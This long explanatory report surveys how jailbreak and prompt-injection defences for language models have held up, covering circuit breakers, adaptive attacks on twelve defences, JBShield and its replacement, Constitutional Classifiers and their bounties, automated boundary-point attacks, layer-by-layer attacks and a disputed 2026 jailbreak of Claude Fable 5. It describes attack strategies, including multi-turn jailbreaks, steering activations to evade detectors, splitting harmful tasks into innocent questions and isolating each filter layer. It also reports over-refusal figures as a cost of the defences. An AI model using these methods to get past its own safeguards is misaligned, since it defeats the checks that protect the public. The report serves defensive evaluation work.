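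Across ten tests, nine of them with an attack, the reported average rate of harmful answers fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral 7B. Prefilling, which had worked on Llama 3 84.9% of the time, now worked 3.3% of the time. Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combined circuit breakers with related methods, had a 0% rate of harmful answers on every test except one attack. The models did about as well as before on tests of general ability, although the share of ordinary user messages that Llama 3 refused rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

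These tests were better than many because the researchers hadn't trained the models on the attacks and some attacks searched for weaknesses in the defended model itself. But the attacks were general methods, mostly taken from earlier work, and weren't designed to exploit how circuit breakers work. Zou and colleagues also limited their main claim to single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message and gets one reply.

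Li, Han and colleagues (2024) removed that limit in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Experienced red-teamers used an ordinary chat window to try to get Llama 3, protected by circuit breakers, to comply with 240 harmful requests. Up to three people worked on each request separately, with 30 minutes each. The red-teamers succeeded on 51.7% of the requests, while six automated attacks together succeeded on 8.3%. A successful human jailbreak took 13.9 minutes on average.

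The same team succeeded on 70.4% of requests against Cygnet. The 0% in the original paper may come from a slightly different set-up, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But the automated tests had also wrongly ranked Cygnet above plain circuit breakers, which were harder for people to break.

The people in this comparison could use several turns and the programs couldn't, so the difference in their results can't be put down to human skill alone. About 92% of the successful jailbreaks across the four defences in the study took more than one turn, which suggests that the extra turns mattered a lot. The red-teamers also noticed that the circuit-breaker model reacted to particular words. One reported that even a harmless question about what doctors do could end in gibberish once the answer mentioned disease. This is one person's impression, but if it was typical, the training had partly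 taught the model to avoid certain words.

### The test that needed the weights

*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) challenged a different part of the original results. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. An embedding attack changes those numbers directly, often to values that no typed text could produce. Zou and colleagues had reported that this attack succeeded only 15.7% of the time on their Mistral model and 9.6% on their Llama 3 model.

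That looked suspicious because, as Athalye and colleagues had argued in 2018, an attack with no limit on its changes should nearly always work. Schwinn and Geisler kept the original code and judge but changed how the search moved, where it started and how many answers it checked. The first two changes raised the success rates to 57.2% and 51.7%, and adding the third raised both to 100%.

The last step also loosened the criterion for success, because it counted a request as broken if any one of 20 answers was harmful. But the first two changes alone had more than tripled both rates, so the original attack was clearly too weak.

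Defenders of circuit breakers can reply that this attack needs access to the model's weights. Zou and colleagues had already called it "unrealistically strong", and Schwinn and Geisler agree that it is unrealistic when a developer keeps the weights private.

The reply is correct, but Zou and colleagues had presented their embedding results as evidence about worst-case attackers, and that evidence turned out to be wrong. The result also matters for anyone relying on circuit breakers to protect a model that people can download. It doesn't show that a typed prompt could work as well as the embedding attack, or that circuit breakers are useless. The same attack also reached 100% on Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral models without circuit breakers, so it can't show whether they helped.

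The evidence from typed attacks is more damaging. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) gave a suffix search a better measure of success, which raised its success rate against Llama 3 with circuit breakers from 2% to 23%. That search needs the weights, but it produces text that anyone could type. The red-teamers in the study by Li and colleagues had no access to the weights. They broke circuit breakers less often than the other three defences, which they broke on 70–88% of requests. The study didn't include an undefended Llama 3, so it can't show how much protection circuit breakers added.

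### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested twelve defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025). The original evaluations had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them. The researchers used both human attackers and automated attacks that learned from each failure, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

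Three of the defences change the text around a prompt. Two of these are spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after any untrusted text. A benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against both, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The third, RPO, adds optimised safety text to the prompt. One kind of attack succeeded against it 96% of the time, and another 98%.

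Another three defences train the model on examples of attacks or harmful text. Circuit breakers failed in every case, this time against text prompts. StruQ also failed in every case tested, and MetaSecAlign, which had reported a 2% attack success rate, failed 96% of the time.

Four of the defences are separate filters: Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The attacks succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and at least 90% of the time against the other three.

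The last two, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. The attack beat Data Sentinel every time. It beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked, so keeping the design secret helped only a little.

Only RPO and circuit breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, while the other ten defences target prompt injection. The study is strong evidence about how people test defences, but it adds only two cases about jailbreaks.

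Nasr and colleagues give results for seven of the defences on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, working as an assistant with tools such as email. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the assistant completed.

| Defence | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
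| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard held up best, but the assistant completed only about half as many tasks with it switched on. This is much like over-refusal, and adjusting PIGuard to block less legitimate work might also make it stop fewer attacks. With GPT-5 Mini in place of Gemini, the fixed attack had a 0% success rate with or without a defence. The adaptive attack's success rate was between 47% and 81%, so the fixed test gave almost no indication of how vulnerable the model was.

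The human attackers came from an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because a large crowd was competing with a single run of a program. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. People still found attacks that the program missed, so a defence that withstands automated attacks may still fail against people.

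Later studies have found the same pattern, though not always to the same degree. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that one adaptive jailbreak succeeded 98% of the time on an undefended AI agent, 97.9% with Meta's Llama Guard 3 filter and 93.4% with SafeHarbor, a newer defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested several of the same prompt-injection defences on a small Qwen model. The most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. On a small Llama model the rise was only 11.5 percentage points. These defences did much better here than against Nasr and colleagues, which is a reminder that the results of adaptive tests also depend on the strength of the attacker.

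### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

JBShield is a useful case because its inventors tested it against adaptive attacks. It checks inside the model for signs that a request is toxic and that it resembles a jailbreak, and flags the request only if both signals are strong enough. A second component then adjusts the model's activations to steer it towards a safe answer. *JBShield* (2025) reports "exceptional robustness" against three kinds of adaptive attack, including a 0% success rate for one kind on Llama 3 8B.

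Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, couldn't reproduce that adaptive test because the original paper gives few details of the attack and they found no public code for it. They built their own attack instead. The first version was designed only to suppress the model's refusal, and JBShield caught nearly every attempt. The final version also suppressed the toxicity signal. The jailbreak signal stayed on every time, but JBShield raised no alarm because it does so only when both signals are on.

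In the strongest of the main tests, this attack succeeded 53.4% of the time against the detector and 30.7% against the component that steers the model. These percentages leave out 12 of the 100 requests, for which the search produced no attack to try. Counting those as failures lowers the rates to about 47% and 27%. Changing the number of examples used to set up JBShield didn't fix the problem, and in one case the rate against the detector rose to 64.1%.

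Derya and Sunar then built a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification, or RTV. It measures how closely the model's activations line up with the refusal direction at three layers and five token positions, which gives a list of 15 numbers, $\mathbf{f}$. RTV compares this list with the lists for ordinary harmless prompts and for plainly harmful ones. For a group with mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the distance is

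$$d = \sqrt{(\mathbf{f} - \boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (\mathbf{f} - \boldsymbol{\mu})}.$$

The covariance adjusts for how much each number normally varies and which ones vary together. If a prompt is too far from both groups, RTV flags it as a likely jailbreak. It lets plainly harmful requests through because the model should refuse those by itself.

RTV caught all 164 of the prompts made to beat JBShield. Derya and Sunar then designed two attacks that assumed full knowledge of RTV. The better one succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as many search steps. They think RTV resists because the attacker has to push the activations away from refusal while keeping them similar to those of a harmless prompt, and these two goals conflict.

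This is a much better test than most new defences get, but JBShield was in the same position in 2025, when its inventors had attacked it themselves and reported that it held. The adaptive tests of RTV used one model and one family of attacks, with at most 600 search steps per request, and most attempts ran out of steps. The successful ones tended to finish early, so more steps might not help much, but a different kind of attack could. Derya and Sunar also tested RTV against nine existing attacks. It caught at least 96% of the prompts from six of them, but only 58% of those from PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request in natural language. JBShield caught 77% of the PAIR prompts. An attacker might therefore do better by ignoring RTV's design and using fluent prose. At its threshold, RTV also flags about 5% of normal prompts, which would be a lot for a product with millions of users.

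### Is an attacker with unlimited effort a fair standard?

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much computing power it takes to break. They argue that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of processors isn't secure in the way that encryption is.

One could object that chatbots don't need to be as secure as encryption. Real attackers have limited time, money and skill, and a developer may ban them after a few suspicious attempts. A defence that makes jailbreaking take ten times as long could prevent a lot of harm and still count as "broken" in such a study.

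Attackers didn't need unlimited effort to break most of these defences, although the objection is reasonable. When the automated search succeeded against the prompt-injection defences, it typically took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the defence and the model. Li and colleagues' red-teamers averaged less than 18 minutes per successful jailbreak against every defence they tested on the 240 requests. In some ways that study tested the defences too lightly, since a real attacker could spend days on the one request that matters to them.

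Bans could still make a difference. In the competition, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, but only 0.4% did with MELON. If we treat submissions as independent, someone banned after ten attempts would have had a 69% chance of at least one success without MELON and about a 4% chance with it. Reporting only that people eventually broke MELON leaves out this improvement. But with GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, the success rate per submission was 1.9% without MELON and 2.4% with it, so MELON gave no measurable protection that a ban could add to. These rates are also rough, because participants won money for finding the shortest working attack and may have submitted many attempts that risked failing.

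Developers can ban attackers only for attempts on the live product. Anyone can download an open model and a published defence, practise on them for weeks without being noticed, and then try the result on a product that uses both. They can also share a working attack with people who could never have found it. A limit on the average attacker's effort is therefore a poor guide to a defence's safety if one skilled person can find an attack for everyone else. Such a limit is more useful when attackers have to rebuild the attack for each request, or when the developer keeps the defence private and can change it quickly.

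## How well have classifiers placed around a model held up?

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have held up much better than most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, although outsiders have found universal jailbreaks for several versions. Anthropic keeps the classifiers private and can change them quickly. Hundreds of people have tried to break them, many for prize money.

### From written rules to a filter

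*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built the first generation of these classifiers. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. The one for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and household chemicals, and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals or scaling up their production. The list of allowed topics matters because a classifier trained only on the forbidden ones might learn to block chemistry in general.

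A model without refusal training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates these examples, paraphrases them, and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model invents new attacks. Anthropic adds a pool of harmless requests and trains two classifiers on all of it. When a new threat appears, staff can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

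The input classifier checks the whole prompt, including for attempts to set up a code that would make the answer unreadable to a filter. The output classifier works while the model writes. After each token it estimates

$$p_t = P(\text{the finished answer is harmful} \mid \text{its first } t \text{ tokens}),$$

and if $p_t$ rises above a threshold, the system stops the answer there. Users can therefore read the text as it appears. The drawback is that the system can't take back what it has already shown, and a false alarm at any token cuts off a harmless answer. For this reason, the later part of training scores the classifier on its highest estimate so far, and no longer on each estimate separately.

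### Where the robustness comes from

The model behind the filters still has its refusal training, but the classifiers prevent far more harmful answers. Sharma and colleagues tested several set-ups on a random sample of prompts from their first bounty. A model with no refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, a low figure because participants had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the filters. Refusal training lowered the rate only to 14%. Adding the input classifier brought it down to 2%, and adding both classifiers to 0.5%. Most of this protection is therefore missing when a vetted customer uses the same Claude without classifiers.

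Classifiers are also quicker to repair than a large model. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), training a new one takes 30–40 minutes, plus an hour or two to evaluate it and sometimes days to deploy it. In one trial, Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half of its bounty attacks. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%, but wrongful blocks on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

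### The first bounty

Anthropic's first large test was a private bounty on a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. To earn up to $15,000, they had to find one method that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. Participants knew how the system was designed, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

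None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. One report seemed to succeed, but Anthropic traced the result to a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response. The participants with the best reports mostly exploited the grading. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that earned points by including so much material. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total.

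The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for a commercial product. Like the very strict model in the earlier threshold example, it was robust partly because it blocked almost anything that looked suspicious.

The programmer Simon Willison objected to the goal of the bounty. Willison (2025) argued that a jailbreak which worked on only some of the questions would still have shown worrying gaps. Anthropic's reason for the goal is that a novice would need reliable help with many steps. Suppose a project has ten steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer to each. The chance of getting all ten is then

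$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006.$$

Sharma and colleagues use a similar model to argue that even safeguards that sometimes fail could greatly reduce the danger. But they assume that the steps are independent, and an attacker can retry the ones that fail. Someone who already has most of the expertise may need only one or two answers, so Willison's objection holds for them.

### From 86% to 4.4%

Anthropic then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of allowed topics. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page on the same research, reports a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers on. The classifiers raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. They also raised its refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about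 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance.

This was a fixed test and had the weaknesses of one, although it included some attacks written with classifiers in mind and some techniques that were not used in training. Sharma and colleagues also used their jailbreak dataset to choose the blocking thresholds, which may have made the result look better than it should have.

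The 4.4% and the 3,000 hours of human testing also come from different systems. The human testers attacked the prototype that refused 44% of traffic, while the version with few extra refusals had been tested only against machine-generated attacks. As of January 2025, Anthropic had not yet shown that one system could both resist human attackers and add few refusals.

### The public challenge

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to break a version of its classifiers that guarded against eight questions about chemical weapons. Two days in, it offered $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody finished in the first five days. Then four entrants did, and Anthropic judged that one, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline and said the other two didn't qualify. It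 paid the four a total of $55,000.

The successful methods included role-play, encodings and code words, all of which attackers had used for years. Anthropic counted 339 participants, over 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. Its later safeguards report describes the 339 as the people who got past the first question, so more people probably tried.

Entrants had some advantages over a real attacker. They learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and didn't act against people who kept setting them off. The grader mistakenly refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on the fourth question, though most people ran it again.

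### What "thousands of hours" means

The four successful entrants in the public challenge each spent at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. Anthropic's totals work out to only about 11 hours per participant. For the private bounty, Sharma and colleagues give a central estimate of 4,720 hours, or about 26 per active participant. Most of those hours probably came from people who stopped well short of the time the winners needed. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different classifiers.

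Sharma and colleagues estimated the time spent on the private bounty from usage logs and participants' own reports. Their 90% range is 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and they note that self-reporting may have inflated the estimate.

The hours entrants spent are good evidence that a casual attacker will probably fail, which was not true of most models at the time. They are much weaker evidence about automated attacks or an expert who can spend two months on the problem. The winning jailbreaks usually produced less detail than an unguarded model would have, but this may be partly because entrants moved on as soon as an answer passed.

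In May 2025, when Anthropic prepared to use classifiers with its most capable models, it warned that the production versions might be less robust than the one in the challenge because they were smaller and had to block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic expected that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This claim is much more modest than "no universal jailbreak found" and probably more useful, because it allows for some failures and depends on how quickly the company fixes them.

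### Government testers

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested successive versions of the classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found several universal jailbreaks. Some disguised harmful content so that the classifiers didn't recognise it. Because the classifiers are themselves language models, false statements in a conversation could also make an early version let the conversation through, a weakness Anthropic patched. In response to another jailbreak, Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack.

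The testers had help that the public lacked, including internal documents, unguarded models and the classifiers' scores. Anthropic learned from their success where the design was weak, but that success doesn't show that an outsider could have done the same.

### The second generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traces the main weaknesses to two assumptions. The input classifier relied on harmful requests being recognisable in the prompt, and attackers evaded it by scattering a request through harmless material. The output classifier relied on harmful answers being recognisable without the prompt, and attackers evaded it by having the model disguise its answers.

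These tricks also make the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one such jailbreak and 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may get worse advice, but the gap between the two jailbreak scores suggests a better jailbreak could preserve more of the model's ability.

Anthropic's first remedy was an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the prompt. It worked better but cost 50% more to run. The researchers then put a cheaper classifier in front of it, so that the expensive one only had to check suspicious conversations. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the activations that the main model computes anyway. If $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, the probe calculates

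$$z_t = W^{\top}\psi_t + b,$$

where training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$. A high $z_t$ suggests harmful content. The system smooths these scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word is unlikely to trigger it.

The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines their scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. This works well because the two tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic also argues that a model's activations are harder for an attacker to control than its words. That is plausible if the attacker can't see the activations, but Derya and Sunar's attack on JBShield shows that someone who has a model's weights can learn to manipulate its activations.

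Cunningham and colleagues ran a bounty on each design, again with eight questions. The table counts "high-risk" jailbreaks, which got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Universal jailbreaks got answers to all eight.

| Design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Universal ones | Running cost, first design = 100 | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
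| Separate input and output checks | 13 in 695,000 queries | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the computing required, down from 23.7% for the version it described in 2025.

The improvement in robustness is less certain. If the final design had been exactly as easy to break as the first, participants would have found about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 queries. Treating the finds as independent, the chance of seeing at most one would have been

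$$e^{-3.7}(1 + 3.7) \approx 0.12.$$

The bounty results are encouraging but inconclusive, and they don't show which of the last two designs is harder to jailbreak. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, fewer than in either of the 2025 tests. A bounty can also miss universal jailbreaks. Participants found none in the two-stage design, but experts outside the bounty did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

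Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the 0.38% came from the small sample in 2025. In the later comparison, the first design refused only 0.073% of requests, which makes the drop about a third. The new rate of one refusal in 2,000 requests is still low. Scientists will get more refusals than other users, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. In May 2025, the classifiers Anthropic was about to deploy blocked 72.3% of the questions or answers in a test of practical virology, although the test excludes clearly hazardous material.

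### An automated attack on deployed classifiers

Until 2026, the people who broke these systems had mostly devised their attacks themselves. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) showed that a program could learn to do it using only whether the classifier blocked each attempt, which had seemed like too little information. The program found universal jailbreaks for the biology classifiers around Claude Sonnet 4.5 and for the input classifier around GPT-5, both on the live products.

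Each answer's score is based on how many of the expected technical details it contained, so the results are not attack success rates. The averages leave out empty responses.

| System | No attack | Automated attack, average | Best of 50 tries | Queries used | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 25.5% | 39.9% | 660,000 | $330 |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 75.6% | 94.3% | 800,000 | $210 |

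Simple follow-up prompting raised the average for Claude to 68%. The GPT-5 test used different questions, so the table can't show which company's classifier was stronger. The program attacked only the classifiers. To get past the models' own refusals, the researchers used a simple jailbreak that a person had found, which they describe as much easier to develop.

The low cost alone makes the attack look easier than it is. The program took months to develop, and UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* says that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The companies had also agreed not to ban the accounts involved. The hundreds of thousands of queries set off many alarms, so an ordinary account would probably have lost access long before the program finished.

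Anthropic confirmed that the jailbreak would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak, and both companies reproduced the attack and developed countermeasures. UK AISI doubts that better classifiers will be enough, because attackers can use the same method to search for weaknesses in a new classifier. It recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests. The test on Claude took place on November 27, 2025, four days before Anthropic began trying out the probe-based system on real traffic, so it doesn't show how well that system would resist the attack.

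### Breaking the layers one at a time

Developers often defend classifiers as one layer among several, reasoning that an attack has to get through all of them. Suppose three independent checks each let through one attempt in 100. Someone who learns only that an attempt failed would need about $100^3 = 1{,}000{,}000$ attempts to get past all three. But someone who can tell which check failed can work on each one separately, which takes about $3 \times 100 = 300$ attempts.

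FAR.AI built a layered defence from open models and tested it on a set of requests about catastrophic weapons. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, report that ordinary attacks never succeeded against the best version of the defence, but an attack designed to defeat one layer at a time succeeded on 71% of the requests. That attack depended on knowing which layer had blocked each attempt. When the researchers developed it on one system and used it on another without that feedback, it still succeeded 33% of the time.

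FAR.AI's test systems were small stand-ins for commercial ones, and it didn't train its filters as thoroughly as Anthropic trains its classifiers. But it let the filters block up to 15% of harmless requests, far more than a real product could block. McKenzie and colleagues recommend that developers avoid using publicly available models as filters and hide which layer blocked a request, even by making every refusal take the same time.

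FAR.AI has also tested the real products. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), a FAR.AI newsletter, reports that its team found critical vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4's safeguards and worked with Anthropic to reduce the risk. Before GPT-5's release, the team got past all of its real-time safeguards, and OpenAI dealt with the problem. FAR.AI considers GPT-5's safeguards stronger than those of OpenAI's earlier models.

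### OpenAI's biology safeguards

OpenAI introduced comparable protections for biology in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, and used them again for GPT-5 in August. It classified the agent as "High" capability despite having no definitive evidence that it could help someone make a biological weapon. *Risky Business*, an analysis from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praises that caution and the extent of OpenAI's outside testing.

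Like Anthropic's second-generation design, OpenAI's uses a low-compute check to decide which conversations need a closer look. OpenAI's first check sorts conversations by topic, while Anthropic's probe looks for harm.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI began testing these safeguards in May 2025 and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. It found universal jailbreaks against the monitoring systems, some by hand and some with automated tools. It also found routes by which harmful material could enter or leave the product without being checked. A better classifier wouldn't have closed those routes, and it wouldn't have fixed the software error in Anthropic's first bounty either.

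OpenAI retrained its classifiers on some of these findings and fixed the product settings. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and triggered many alerts. UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. As with Anthropic, UK AISI's testers had unusual access, including the monitor's written reasoning and accounts that OpenAI wouldn't ban.

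OpenAI also reports more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns, a total as hard to interpret as Anthropic's. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several jailbreaks. Participants had to keep everything they found confidential, so their silence doesn't mean that the safeguards held. Developments Today's *A bug bounty aimed at biology risk* (2026) describes a similar offer for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with five questions and the same top prize.

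### Narrow coverage

Classifiers protect only the subjects they cover. SC Media reported that within a day of GPT-5's release, at least three groups said they had got it to explain how to make explosive devices. This isn't evidence that the biology classifiers failed, because they weren't designed to block such answers, but readers won't learn that from a headline saying that someone has "jailbroken GPT-5". The difference in protection can be large. Davies puts the time to unlock help with biological misuse at 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

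Keeping a classifier's coverage narrow helps developers limit wrongful refusals and, as Anthropic points out, leaves fewer people with a reason to look for jailbreaks. A wider filter would lose both advantages. Cybersecurity is an example, because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions, and Anthropic's cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5 soon became controversial.

Anthropic says that even within weapons research, its protection is weaker against approaches it hasn't focused on and against projects that need only a little help from a model. An attacker could also try to pass the vetting for unfiltered access or steal a vetted customer's login details. Anthropic considers this unlikely, partly because it monitors those accounts.

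### Harmful work in harmless pieces

Some participants in Anthropic's first bounty divided a dangerous task into questions that looked innocent. An exchange classifier can recognise that the questions are related if they appear in the same conversation, but a user can ask them in separate conversations. If a question about growing cells or sterilising equipment is harmless by itself, a classifier that allows it is working correctly. Lowering the threshold for blocking would mostly affect students and laboratory technicians.

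Anthropic considers it unlikely that someone could get significant help this way and says it designed its classifiers to block such attempts, but its safeguards report gives no separate test result for this kind of attack. Monitoring an account over several weeks could reveal a pattern that no single conversation shows, but not if the person splits the questions across accounts or different companies' models.

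The attacker still has to know which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. A novice usually can't do that, and Anthropic built its classifiers mainly with novices in mind. A trained biologist could plan the project alone and ask a model only about the parts that look routine.

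## Was Claude Fable 5 jailbroken in June 2026?

The answer depends on what counts as a jailbreak. Several people got Fable 5 to do things that its safeguards should have blocked, and British government testers had done the same before it launched. There is no public evidence that anyone found a universal jailbreak that month, or that anyone got help from the model that weaker models couldn't have given. But the US government treated one reported bypass as grounds for restricting the model, and Anthropic took it offline for almost three weeks.

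### What Anthropic claimed at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which is much better at breaking into software than Anthropic's earlier public models. In one test, Anthropic gave its models known crashes in Firefox and asked them to write exploits, programs that use a flaw to take control of software. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Fable's cyber safeguards are meant to keep that ability from people who would misuse it.

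Fable 5's safeguards have a two-stage design based on Anthropic's second-generation classifiers, and on most interfaces Opus 4.8 answers the requests they flag. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In a test of exploit writing, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average, so Fable could do part of a task first. Anthropic concludes that Fable is no more useful to a hacker than Opus 4.8, because Opus ends up doing the work.

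That conclusion only holds if attackers can't get past the safeguards. Anthropic's launch announcement cited over 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing without a universal jailbreak, but most of those hours went into attacking a different model. In the longer safety document published with Fable, Anthropic explains that the public bounty used Opus 4.8 with similar but not identical safeguards. Participants made about 100,000 attempts, or one every 36 seconds on average, so most can't have been elaborate. They found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on one of the simpler tasks. A private bounty on Fable itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of which was a successful jailbreak.

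Participants in the bounties couldn't run highly automated attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, and a real attacker might do both. Anthropic partly made up for this with an automated attacker that could rewind and had up to 400 turns to complete each short hacking task. The attacker completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable.

The most important result came from UK AISI, which had only a short time to test the final safeguards before launch. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. About two days later, they had extended the jailbreak to longer tasks. The model sometimes took several malicious steps in these tasks, but the testers couldn't reliably get it to complete an attack. UK AISI warned against treating these times as a measure of robustness,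 because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

In the launch announcement, Anthropic described this as "progress towards" a universal jailbreak. That was accurate, but a reader could easily have missed that testers had already got past the safeguards. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, also found a method for exploiting a Firefox flaw using Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards. It needed five days to adapt the method to the launch version, and the method didn't work on other tasks. Anthropic said only that it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

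### Pliny's screenshots

Soon after the launch, Pliny the Liberator announced on X that Fable had been "liberated". According to SecurityWeek, Pliny used several AI agents to get answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, and also posted what appeared to be Fable's system prompt.

Anthropic disputed that Fable had written all of the answers and that they revealed anything new. It also argued that Pliny had only coaxed the model past its own refusals, which it said is possible with nearly every language model, and had not defeated the separate classifiers. Anthropic holds that a true jailbreak must get past those core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had done this.

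This definition is much narrower than the usual one. Fable's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. By Anthropic's standard, someone who got detailed advice on manipulating a vulnerable person would therefore not have jailbroken Fable, even if the model had been trained to refuse. But Anthropic lists refusal training among Fable's safeguards, so getting past it is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense even if the user doesn't get past any classifier.

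But Pliny's screenshots were weak evidence too, and the system prompt is even weaker, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

### The order of June 12

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a US government export control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, describes running a script that sent Fable a message about once a minute until it stopped working at 9:59 that evening.

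According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter cited national security but gave no details, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

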